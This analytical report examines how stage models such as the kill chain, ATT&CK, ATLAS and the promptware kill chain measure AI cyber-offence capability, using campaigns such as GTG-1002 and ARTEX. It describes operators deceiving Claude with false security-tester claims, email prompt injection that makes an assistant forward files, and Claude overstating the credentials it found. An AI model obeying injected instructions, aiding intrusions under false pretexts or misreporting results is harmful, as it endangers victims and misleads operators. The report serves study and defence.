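The simulation's range is much more informative than any single figure. With the AI of October 2025, 90 per cent of the totals fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, so the upper end is about 200 times the lower end. For AI that solves all the benchmark tasks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The width of these ranges supports Murray and colleagues' advice against using the exact numbers for decisions.

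Much of this uncertainty is unrelated to AI. The researchers estimated the number of groups by starting with about 700 ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks using software supplied by others. They estimated what share work in groups of about ten, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. This left about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. That range alone would put the baseline anywhere from about $10 million to $410 million.

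Some factors also depend on one another. For example, one estimate of 350 attempts a year came from dividing the number of successful attacks that criminals are thought to make by an assumed success rate of about 10 per cent. At the 6.4 per cent rate the researchers later calculated, the same number of successes would require about 550 attempts. The researchers chose 200 attempts a year, mainly because they doubted that a group of ten could manage many more.

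The AI figures in the table come from five simulated experts, which the researchers created by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented professional profiles. The nine human experts who assessed this scenario expected much larger increases in total harm, some more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Their estimates also sometimes fell as the AI improved, as the small drop in Execution shows.

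The estimate depends on the assumption that every tactic must succeed. A criminal who steals the data but fails to encrypt it can still demand money, and Murray and colleagues note that some groups now only steal. If either theft or encryption were enough, and the two were independent once the attacker controlled the network, the baseline success rate would be about 10 per cent instead of 6.4 per cent. That increase would be as large as the one from adding AI in the table, although a partial success would probably cause less damage.

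Across the nine scenarios, the tactics that benefit most are Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Impact, though the report's summary omits Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. This finding is partly a product of the method. In the ransomware scenario, the experts re-estimated only these five tactics, because the researchers didn't ask for new values when the baseline was at least 85 per cent. The rule is sensible, since a tactic at 85 per cent has little room to improve, but it prevents tactics such as Exfiltration from showing any uplift.

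The link to actual test results is also weak. The study uses two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Neither measures lateral movement well, but the researchers used Cybench for that tactic because a few of its tasks involve several servers. They also linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench, while acknowledging that the two may be unrelated. Experts therefore had to judge how success on tasks such as cryptography puzzles would affect a criminal's negotiations with a company.

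The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with better protection. Murray and colleagues justify the second assumption by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption leaves out one of the Golden Gate Institute's three conditions, so the results are best read as estimates of the harm if defences stay as they are.

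Even so, disagreements with the study are much easier to locate than disagreements with a statement such as "AI provides significant uplift". Someone who rejects the study's conclusion can say whether they dispute the number of groups, the 65 per cent for Lateral Movement or the assumption that every tactic must succeed.

### What AI developers' thresholds measure

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes how the Forum's members apply such thresholds to cyberattacks. It recommends using an established scheme, such as Lockheed Martin's or ATT&CK, to set out a clear kill chain for each threat, and then identifying where AI would remove an important obstacle. Companies can then choose tests for those points.

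The Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, since a single test is rarely conclusive. It suggests checking whether a model is much better than existing resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining privileges and attacking hardened targets. But it says it is still unclear which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Stage models therefore help companies decide what to test but don't provide a way to combine the results.

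A threshold based on risk would measure danger most directly, and SaferAI's method is designed to support one. The Forum considers such thresholds difficult to use because the estimates are so uncertain. Most companies instead describe what the model must be able to do. These are condensed versions of the cyber thresholds that the Forum listed in January 2026, with only the highest level for Microsoft and OpenAI:

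| Developer | The model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate exploiting them |
| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enables fraud that causes widespread economic damage |
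| Microsoft | Helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or an expert attack hardened targets in new ways |
| OpenAI | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of whole attack on hardened targets |

None of these thresholds requires a success rate at every stage or a set share of ATT&CK techniques. Several focus on zero-days, which are used in only part of an attack, while others require a whole attack or refer to harm. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both ran the same tests.

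Google DeepMind's wording is closest to SaferAI's formula, since expected harm depends on how many people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. But the wording in the Forum's list gives no dollar amount. If AI raised the harm from ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies from $102 million to $246 million a year, a reader couldn't tell from the wording alone whether the additional $144 million was "severe".

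The Forum also points out that most thresholds focus on how much a model helps unskilled people and include little about the most capable state groups, which could do the greatest harm. A test of beginners can't show how much a model helps such a group.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a company applying its highest cyber threshold. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

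Either of the two conditions in the table is enough. The announcement doesn't specify which one Astra met, but nearly all the evidence it describes concerns zero-days and exploits. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome. Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. In tests led by experts, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

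The results OpenAI announced fall mainly under weaponization and exploitation in the kill chain. The operating system result would also count as Privilege Escalation in ATT&CK. OpenAI relied on very strong results in one part of an attack, which its zero-day condition allows. The announcement reports no tests of phishing, lateral movement or data theft, and no attack on a whole network, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have based its decision on a full profile of the stages.

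This is a reasonable way to set a safety threshold, because zero-days have been expensive and defenders can't patch a flaw they don't know about. It doesn't show that attacks of every kind will increase. The ransomware groups in SaferAI's scenario already have plenty of victims who haven't patched known flaws, so finding new flaws may not be what limits them. Zero-days matter much more to an attacker whose target installs patches promptly.

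The published evidence doesn't fully show that the condition was met as written. The condition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and the announcement describes successes against only a few. Experts also led some of the tests, and the announcement doesn't specify how much they helped. Irregular's separate tests produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That result may be compatible with the announcement, because the tests differed and companies have no common definition of "hardened". OpenAI may also have stronger evidence that it hasn't published. Because this was a safety decision, it was sensible to act before the condition was fully proved.

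GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on AISI's hardened Zero Energy range is more relevant to OpenAI's condition about whole attacks. That result supports the decision, though the September announcement doesn't cite it.

Astra crossed the threshold, but OpenAI still released it after strengthening its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the model's restrictions on cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for repeated misuse, should lower the real risk, but the refusal rate doesn't show by how much.

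Google gave more weight to whole attacks when it placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level. The model failed every simulated attack, which probably mattered because its results on individual challenges looked much more alarming. In making this decision, Google's experts also considered the costs of separate stages.

Google DeepMind has since revised its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The current version, 3.1, published in April 2026, still lists cyber among its categories of misuse and adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes this addition but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

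## How MITRE's catalogues record AI, and what they leave out

Several of the developers' thresholds depend on how much of an attack an AI system can carry out without human help. Investigators of real intrusions also want to know this, and many record their findings in ATT&CK. Anthropic argues that ATT&CK has no way to record the most dangerous thing AI now does for attackers, linking the steps of an attack and choosing the next one. MITRE has been adding entries about AI, but its general principle is to catalogue what attackers do, whatever tool they use.

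That dispute concerns attacks made with AI, such as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware. MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems separately, in ATLAS. In one such attack, a criminal hides instructions in an email so that the victim's AI assistant reads them and forwards private files. People often call both kinds of attack "AI threats", but they require different tests and defences.

### The structure of ATLAS

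MITRE organised ATLAS like ATT&CK, into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. In September 2025 ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and was about a sixth the size of ATT&CK. Most of its tactics have the same names as tactics in ATT&CK. MITRE's data file for ATLAS links its Reconnaissance tactic to the one in ATT&CK, but gives it a separate ID and a definition that includes finding out about the victim's AI capabilities and research. Two tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK: AI Model Access, which means getting to a model to probe or misuse it, and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack for a particular model.

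The two catalogues also differ in the evidence they require. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS also includes techniques that only researchers have shown to work, and marks each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Only "realized" means that real attackers have used the technique. Including the others is sensible in a young field, where a catalogue limited to real attacks would be nearly empty, but it makes a long list of ATLAS techniques weaker evidence of a present threat than an equally long list from ATT&CK.

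Many recent additions concern AI agents. In autumn 2025 MITRE added techniques for finding out how a victim's agent is set up, taking credentials from its configuration, and sending data out through its tools. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that began in 2024 and finished a phase of work in April 2026. (Marissa Dotter also helped design OCCULT.) The project helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 defensive measures and more than 20 case studies. It also produced a filter for sorting techniques by maturity and a first "rapid response" report on a new incident.

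ATLAS now has monthly releases, while ATT&CK has two main releases a year. Attacks on AI agents change quickly enough to justify the monthly schedule, but it gives evaluators who use ATLAS even more reason to state which version they used.

### When the target is an AI agent

The target determines which catalogues an evaluator needs. If a model attacks an ordinary company network in a cyber range, ATT&CK is enough, however advanced the model is. If the simulated company has an AI assistant that reads email and searches files, the evaluator also needs ATLAS, because the attacker can try to take control of the assistant.

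The promptware kill chain, which Ben Nassi, Bruce Schneier and colleagues proposed in 2026, is a stage model for such attacks. "Promptware" is their term for malicious instructions that behave like malware once an AI system has read them. They took familiar stage names and gave several of them new meanings:

| Promptware stage | When the target is an AI agent | In an ordinary network attack |
|---|---|---|
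| Initial access | The agent reads malicious instructions, for example in an email | The attacker gets into the network |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get past the model's safety training | The attacker gains the rights of a more powerful account |
| Reconnaissance | The agent reveals which tools and data it can reach | The attacker studies the target, usually before breaking in |
| Persistence | The instructions stay in the agent's memory or in files it consults | The attacker keeps access after a restart or a changed password |
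| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from outside | A compromised machine contacts the attacker's server |
| Lateral movement | The instructions spread to other users, agents or services | The attacker moves to other machines |
| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, spends money or operates a device | The attacker steals or damages data |

Reconnaissance comes third here because the attacker can get the agent to do it after taking control. The change in privilege escalation matters more for evaluation. Getting past a model's safety training takes skill with language, while becoming an administrator on a Windows network takes knowledge of operating systems. A model could be excellent at one and very poor at the other, so averaging the two into a single "privilege escalation" score could misrepresent both abilities.

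Some simulated attacks need both catalogues. MITRE's *Data from AI Services*, an ATLAS entry, notes that a company's agents may have access to tools and data that its users can't reach directly. An attacker could get a password out of such an agent and then log in with it. The first step belongs in ATLAS and the second, Valid Accounts, in ATT&CK, so a test scored with only one catalogue would miss one of the steps.

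MITRE's two catalogues overlap. In the ATLAS technique *Generate Malicious Commands*, the attacker uses a language model to write commands during an intrusion, and the model may have no connection to the victim. Its example is LAMEHUG, malware used by the Russian group APT28. ATT&CK lists the same malware as an example of attackers obtaining AI, so an analyst counting cases across both catalogues could count it twice.

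### AI as a tool in ATT&CK

In 2024, MITRE added Artificial Intelligence to ATT&CK as a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities. It covers attackers who get access to a language model to help with research, scripts, phishing or malware. Besides LAMEHUG, the examples include LazyWiper, a destructive program. Analysts believe a language model wrote it because the comments in its code make no sense. This is fairly weak evidence, and nonsensical comments will become a less useful sign of AI authorship as models write better ones.

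Version 19, released in April 2026, added two related techniques. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers attackers who use a chatbot to research targets, and cites the Iranian group APT42 and the North Korean group Kimsuky. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) covers making text, images, audio or video for deception. The label is the same whether the attacker produces the content in-house, gets it from somebody else or makes it with AI.

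All three entries treat AI as part of the preparation for an attack. This fits LAMEHUG least well, because its AI label falls under Resource Development even though the malware gets commands from a language model after infecting a machine. MITRE also warns that much of the activity happens where the target can't see it. In practice, analysts can apply these labels only if an AI company shares what it saw or the attackers leave their prompts or code behind.

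Version 20, in October, added what MITRE's release notes call "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for business networks, and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) summarises Gambit Security's investigation of that breach. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into at least nine public bodies, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 150 gigabytes of data. The data included 195 million citizen records, more than Mexico's population, so many people must appear more than once.

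Accounts of the breach differ in some details. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, refers to "hackers" and dates the end of the theft to January. It reports that Claude, and at times ChatGPT, found vulnerabilities and wrote scripts to exploit them. Gambit's researchers found that the attacker combined this automation with manual work. A campaign entry in ATT&CK can describe such a mixture in words, but the technique labels attached to it don't show whether a person or an AI carried out each step.

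### GTG-1002

Anthropic's case for changing ATT&CK rests mainly on GTG-1002, a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

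The group built a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The framework tracked the attack's progress, collected the results and used them to choose the next tasks. Nearly all the hacking tools were standard open-source programs, and the group's own development work went mostly into connecting them. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Deceiving the model in this way is an attack on an AI system, so the campaign also has a place in ATLAS.

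People chose the targets and approved three kinds of action: moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and taking data out. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

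In these two examples, people account for only about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic estimates that people did 10 to 20 per cent of the tactical work across the whole campaign, and AI did the rest. The difference presumably comes from work such as choosing targets and checking results. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests. These are good evidence that no person was typing the commands, but an estimate based on them gives a thousand routine queries more weight than one decision to break in.

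### Anthropic's objection

Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, yet GTG-1002 had the highest possible risk score. Across the study, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk, at 0.27.

They conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. Its AI agent carried out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration as one operation and made decisions as it went. They point out that ATT&CK has no ID for running a kill chain autonomously, for an AI system's decision to change direction, or for execution without human intervention. They want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" for behaviour that links several techniques, and in June 2026 they reported that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

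The correlation of 0.27 supports only part of this argument. It is good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to judge an attacker, as MITRE's warning against using ATT&CK as a checklist already implied, but it isn't evidence that orchestration is the missing factor. To show that, Anthropic would need to rate how far each of the 832 accounts relied on orchestration and compare those ratings with the harm done. GTG-1002 is one case, and it would have scored highly anyway. The score also counts the attacker's threat profile and the impact, and GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies.

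The evidence about labels is stronger. By August 2026, MITRE had its own entry for the campaign, which listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques alphabetically. Claude Code appears in 23 of the descriptions, so a reader will learn that AI did most of the work. But software that compares campaigns by ID number will find only one label that identifies AI as a tool, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence. A group that used a chatbot once to write a script could have the same label.

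The two sets of labels also differ on Lateral Movement. Guru and colleagues recorded two techniques from that tactic, Remote Services: SSH and Exploitation of Remote Services. MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but none of its 26 entries belongs to the tactic. The difference probably arose because Anthropic had the attackers' conversations, while MITRE worked from published reports. Anyone using only MITRE's ID numbers would miss the tactic that Guru and colleagues found to be the strongest marker of high risk.

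### ARTEX

A year after GTG-1002, attackers no longer needed to build their own framework. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, warned of highly automated intrusions using ARTEX and similar programs, in which AI agents do the kind of work penetration testers do. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises findings by the security company CrowdStrike on a Chinese-linked espionage group that began using ARTEX on 17 October. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days.

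In ARTEX, a main agent assigns work to planning agents and worker agents, which store what they learn in a shared record. If one route into a network fails, they try another. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the total that AISI allowed for an attempt at The Last Ones. The techniques were familiar, and a person still chose the targets and gave instructions at some decision points.

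The group attacked more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or less than 5 per cent. The true number may be higher, since investigators don't see every victim. Even nine intrusions in 11 days is a lot for one group, and a low success rate matters less when the attacker can try so many targets.

By December, governments were dealing with the same kind of attack. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) adds that investigators have linked recent breaches at the CIA and the Treasury to such frameworks, and that Switzerland has confirmed its first intrusions carried out with an AI agent's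 help.

Otto also describes a campaign that shows what ATT&CK leaves out. Italy's cybersecurity agency found a system with six agents. Five gathered information, mapped targets, looked for flaws, broke in and kept access, all of which an analyst could label with existing techniques. The sixth assigned tasks to the others and reviewed the results, which has no obvious label.

### The case for recording behaviour

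MITRE holds that a catalogue of behaviour shouldn't change every time attackers get a better tool. The Russian security company Positive Technologies writes in its summary, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but "the underlying actions remain the same". Hermes Codex's *mitre attack v19 analysis* similarly says that, in MITRE's view, AI changes the scale of attacks and the tools involved but not the attackers' aims.

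This approach makes practical sense because a stolen password works the same way whether a person or an agent types it, and a second login factor stops both. If MITRE made a separate AI version of each technique, ATT&CK would double in size and defenders would often be unable to tell which version they were seeing. CISA supports MITRE's approach in its advice, writing that the new frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use. It recommends familiar measures such as prompt patching, stronger logins and fewer systems exposed to the internet.

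CISA's statement is a little too broad, at least for procedures, the most detailed level. Otto reports that the agents Italy observed sometimes wrote new malicious code on the spot to get past security tools. The technique is old, but it means defenders can no longer rely on recognising code from earlier attacks. The kill chain's original argument depended on attackers reusing parts of their earlier attacks, such as code.

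MITRE also makes exceptions to its own principle. Query Public AI Services differs from the older technique of searching open websites mainly in the tool the attacker uses, but MITRE gives it a separate entry because, it says, AI can collect and analyse public information at scale. CISA says the new frameworks add speed and scale to the rest of an attack. If speed and scale justify a separate entry for research with a chatbot, they would seem to justify one for an agent that runs an intrusion.

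Orchestration, or deciding what to do next, is an activity rather than a tool, and human attackers have always done it. ATT&CK never had a label for it, probably because a label that applied to every intrusion would have given defenders no useful information. Now a person may make all of these decisions, a few of them or almost none, and the difference affects how many victims one group can attack at once.

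### Orchestration in version 20

Version 20 doesn't contain the cross-cutting categories that Anthropic asked for. Its Enterprise catalogue has the same 15 tactics as version 19, and MITRE's April and October notes list the same kinds of entry: techniques, groups, software, campaigns and various aids to defence. The October summary doesn't mention orchestration or specify what the "AI-enabled" techniques cover.

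A technique for AI orchestration would meet only part of Anthropic's objection, because MITRE would have to put it under one or more tactics, although orchestration serves all of them. The technique would also be a yes-or-no label for something that varies by degree. These four campaigns might all qualify:

| Campaign | What people did | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Chose targets, approved exploitation, the use of credentials and the removal of data | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins |
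| Mexican government breach, 2025–26 | Did part of the hacking by hand | At least nine public bodies |
| ARTEX espionage campaign, October 2026 | Chose targets, gave instructions at some decision points | Over 200 targets in 11 days, nine confirmed break-ins |
| CyberStrikeAI campaign, reported November 2026 | Chose targets, broke in and did the first reconnaissance by hand | Educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries |

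The last of these, which Zorz also describes, used another ready-made framework. Its agent set up lasting access and examined the machine within two minutes of being installed. Three to four days later, the attackers controlled the network's main administrator accounts. A label for orchestration would make this campaign look like the ARTEX one, although a person carried out the break-in.

MITRE is therefore right not to rewrite its techniques around AI, although the techniques alone no longer describe an attack well enough, as Anthropic argues. Most of the missing information belongs in the description of a whole campaign, where MITRE could add standard fields for who chose each step, how often a person intervened, how long the steps took and how many targets the attackers pursued at once. The Attack Flow format can already record the order of steps, so it would be a natural place to note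 who chose them.

Evaluators can publish the same four facts next to their ATT&CK labels without waiting for MITRE, because they control their own tests and have complete logs. Investigators of real attacks often won't know all four. They can see from a victim's logs that commands arrived too fast for a person to type, but not whether someone approved the plan beforehand.

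## Attacks that skip, merge or repeat stages

Security specialists objected to the kill chain's fixed sequence of stages long before AI agents ran intrusions. Agents make some of those objections more serious and raise new ones. If an attacker can skip stages, work on several at once or repeat them many times, a separate score for each stage may no longer be very informative.

### Criticism from before AI

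Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that the model is mostly about malware crossing the edge of a network. The first six stages cover the break-in, which he thought took relatively little time, while the seventh can involve months of work and thousands of small steps. Some attacks also skip stages. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may need no exploit or malware, and a dishonest employee already has access to the network.

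Engel recommended systems that detect unusual behaviour inside a network, and he had co-founded a company in that field. He overstated his case when he wrote that defenders can't directly influence the first three stages, because Lockheed Martin's team had blocked the malicious PowerPoint file of March 2009 at delivery, the third stage. His point about the seventh stage has held up better, since Booz Allen had to divide that stage into four to tell AI models apart.

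Ferazza (2022), in *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model*, calls the kill chain the most criticised of the three models. He reports that the seventh stage can last up to five years in advanced attacks, and that the FBI and the US Department of Justice created a separate version for insiders.

Others tried to fix the model by extending it. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, a 2016 conference talk by Malone, adds two more chains after the original one. In the first added chain, the intruder explores the company's network, exploits internal systems, gains privileges and moves towards the target. The second covers attackers who want to manipulate a particular system, for example to redirect bank transfers. They have to study that system, break into it, and write and install malware for it.

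Malone's version has three stages called reconnaissance. They involve reading conference websites, mapping a company's network and studying the manuals of a payment system. An AI model could be excellent at the first and poor at the third, so a single reconnaissance score could be misleading even for an attack that follows the stages in order.

### The Unified Kill Chain

The best-known repair is the Unified Kill Chain, which Paul Pols developed in 2017 with Leiden University and the Dutch security company Fox-IT. Pols, in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, his master's thesis, built it partly by studying the Russian group also known as APT28. It combines the kill chain with ATT&CK. The current version has 18 phases in three groups:

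| Group | Phases |
|---|---|
| In: getting a foothold | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Delivery, Social Engineering, Exploitation, Persistence, Defense Evasion, Command & Control |
| Through: spreading inside the network | Pivoting, Discovery, Privilege Escalation, Execution, Credential Access, Lateral Movement |
| Out: achieving the goal | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact, Objectives |

Pivoting means using a compromised machine to reach systems that the attacker can't reach directly. The phases have a typical order, but an attacker may skip phases, repeat them or take them out of sequence. Each group of phases can also work as a loop. An attacker who fails to get in tries again with a different delivery method, and one who has got in may repeat the middle group on machine after machine until they have enough access. The Target breach fits this model fairly well, because the attackers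 could go through the first group once at the refrigeration contractor and again at Target.

A model that allows any phase to be missing or out of place describes more attacks than the original kill chain but predicts less about each one. Under the original, the attacker has to get through every stage, and defenders can act on that. The flexible model's main advantage over ATT&CK's unordered tactics is its three groups, which at least separate getting in from spreading and from doing harm.

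### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the routes an attacker could take, rather than a single sequence of stages. Each point is a position the attacker could be in, such as "has an ordinary employee's password" or "controls the mail server", and each arrow is an action that leads from one position to another. Several arrows can leave the same point, and routes can meet again later. BloodHound, the program that OCCULT used for comparison, draws this kind of graph for Windows networks.

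A defender can stop an attack modelled as a chain by blocking any one link, but has to block every route to the goal when the attack is modelled as a graph. The most efficient way to do that is often to block a point that many routes share. Analysts can also attach times to the graph's arrows. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* describes an early example, the "compromise graph" of McQueen and colleagues, which had five stages (reconnaissance, breach, penetrate, escalation and damage). They looked for the weakest links according to how long an attacker would probably need to compromise them.

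Graphs describe attacks by AI agents better than chains do, but they are harder to use in evaluation. Building a graph requires detailed knowledge of the network, and the graph goes out of date whenever an administrator changes something. It also omits flaws that nobody has discovered. Each graph describes only one network, so results from different graphs are difficult to compare.

### Working on several stages at once

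An AI agent can read a system's response, change its plan and try again within seconds, so scouting, exploitation and lateral movement can become one continuous loop. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises Microsoft's analysis of an intrusion at an internet provider, in which the attackers used the CyberStrikeAI framework. Seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered, the attackers had gone from examining a server to querying subscriber records. By the thirteenth minute, they had put web shells on three more servers. When direct outbound connections failed, they turned one of the compromised servers into a relay. Data collection, spreading and work on the relay overlapped.

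These events still have familiar labels, such as Collection, Lateral Movement and Command and Control, but an analyst has to decide where one activity ends and the next begins. Some actions also serve two purposes. Querying a database can be Discovery if the attacker wants to learn what it contains and Collection if they want to keep the answers. Pauses and changes of tool sometimes help an analyst distinguish the two when the intruder is human, but an agent that does both in the same minute may leave no such clues.

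Analysts had trouble dividing intrusions into stages before AI. The industry study that put lateral movement at about 80 per cent of intruders' time presumably defined it broadly. Malone counted finding a way through the network as internal reconnaissance, so he allowed only four hours for lateral movement out of weeks inside the network. Human intruders also go back and forth between activities. The reply to this objection is therefore that analysts should label each action and record its time, and need not divide the whole intrusion into periods.

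That works for labelling, but it doesn't fix scores based on the furthest stage an attacker reached. By that measure, the intruders at the internet provider reached the kill chain's last stage after seven minutes, when they had barely begun to spread. Such a score is more reliable in a range designed so that attackers must complete all the other steps before they can reach the goal.

### Two routes to the same records

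An agent can also try many routes, sometimes in parallel, so skill at one stage may make up for weakness at another. The ARTEX espionage campaign of October 2026 broke into its targets in quite different ways. At a pharmaceutical company, Zorz reports, the agent combined software flaws to reach the cloud systems and worked its way up to an administrator's account. At a Greek government body, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 data export, which probably nobody had changed since. The agent used them to read mailboxes, where it found information that helped it reach the internal network.

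In an invented example of how this affects stage scores, two AI models try to steal a company's customer records. Each can get in by exploiting a flaw in a web server or by using a stolen password, and must then find and copy the records. Attempts succeed or fail independently, and a failed attempt has no consequences.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the web server | 90% | 50% |
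| Getting in with a stolen password | 10% | 50% |
| Finding and copying the records | 80% | 80% |
| Average of the three scores | 60% | 60% |
| The three scores multiplied | 7% | 20% |
| Chance of success if either way in is enough | 73% | 60% |

The two models have the same average score, but Model A succeeds more often. It fails to get in only if both routes fail, so its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 91 per cent, and its overall chance of success is 80 per cent of that, or about 73 per cent. Multiplying all the scores treats every step as necessary, which wrongly makes Model B look almost three times as dangerous. Model A's poor score with passwords hardly matters, because raising it from 10 to 50 per cent would lift the overall chance by only three points. Making the last step certain would lift it by 18.

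Defences also affect the two models differently. If the company patches the web server, Model A's chance of success falls from 73 to 8 per cent and Model B's only from 60 to 40, so which model ranks higher depends on the company's defences. If the company makes stolen passwords useless instead, Model A still succeeds 72 per cent of the time.

The result changes again if half of all failed attempts to get in lead the company to shut the attacker out. Model A still succeeds about 72 per cent of the time if it starts with the web server, but only 40 per cent if it starts with the password. Model B succeeds 50 per cent of the time whichever it tries first. Success can now depend on the model's skill in choosing which route to try first, which none of the three scores measures.

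Evaluators can correct for part of this without giving up the labels. ATT&CK puts both ways of getting in under Initial Access, so a tester could score the tactic by whether the model gets in at all. SaferAI's risk models already combine alternative techniques within a tactic in the same way as the example. The correction is harder when one tactic replaces another. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) quotes the ARTEX operator's instruction to the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. An agent that finds an unmonitored machine has less need to hide, so Discovery has partly replaced Stealth. GPT-6 Astra's mediocre evasion results are therefore less reassuring for a company that monitors only some of its computers.

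Some attacks skip much of the usual sequence. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, argues that the ARTEX campaigns relied on neither zero-days nor the most capable models. He cites reports on breaches at South Korean financial institutions, in which attackers found web services that returned sensitive data and queried them in bulk. An attack like that may not require malware, lasting access or movement between machines, so a low score for any of these would be weak evidence of whether a model could carry it out.

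### Routes the designer did not plan

Test designers can score only the routes they have thought of, unless they judge the outcome alone. AISI did so on Zero Energy, which had no planted route. When a range awards points for planned steps, a model that finishes by a shortcut may score lower than one that follows the planned route but never finishes.

Agents also change routes in real intrusions, as they did at the internet provider and in the ARTEX campaign. In these cases they combined known methods in an order nobody had prescribed, rather than inventing new ones.

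Testers can handle new combinations by recording everything a model does and labelling it afterwards. This takes more work than checking off planned steps, but an ATT&CK profile of the model's actual route is more useful to defenders. If the model used an entirely new technique, the testers would have to describe it in words and propose it to MITRE.

### Less time to interrupt an attack

Speed threatens the original purpose of the kill chain more directly, because it leaves defenders less time to interrupt each stage. In Malone's formulation, the defence succeeds if it can detect and remove an intruder in less time than the intruder needs to achieve the goal.

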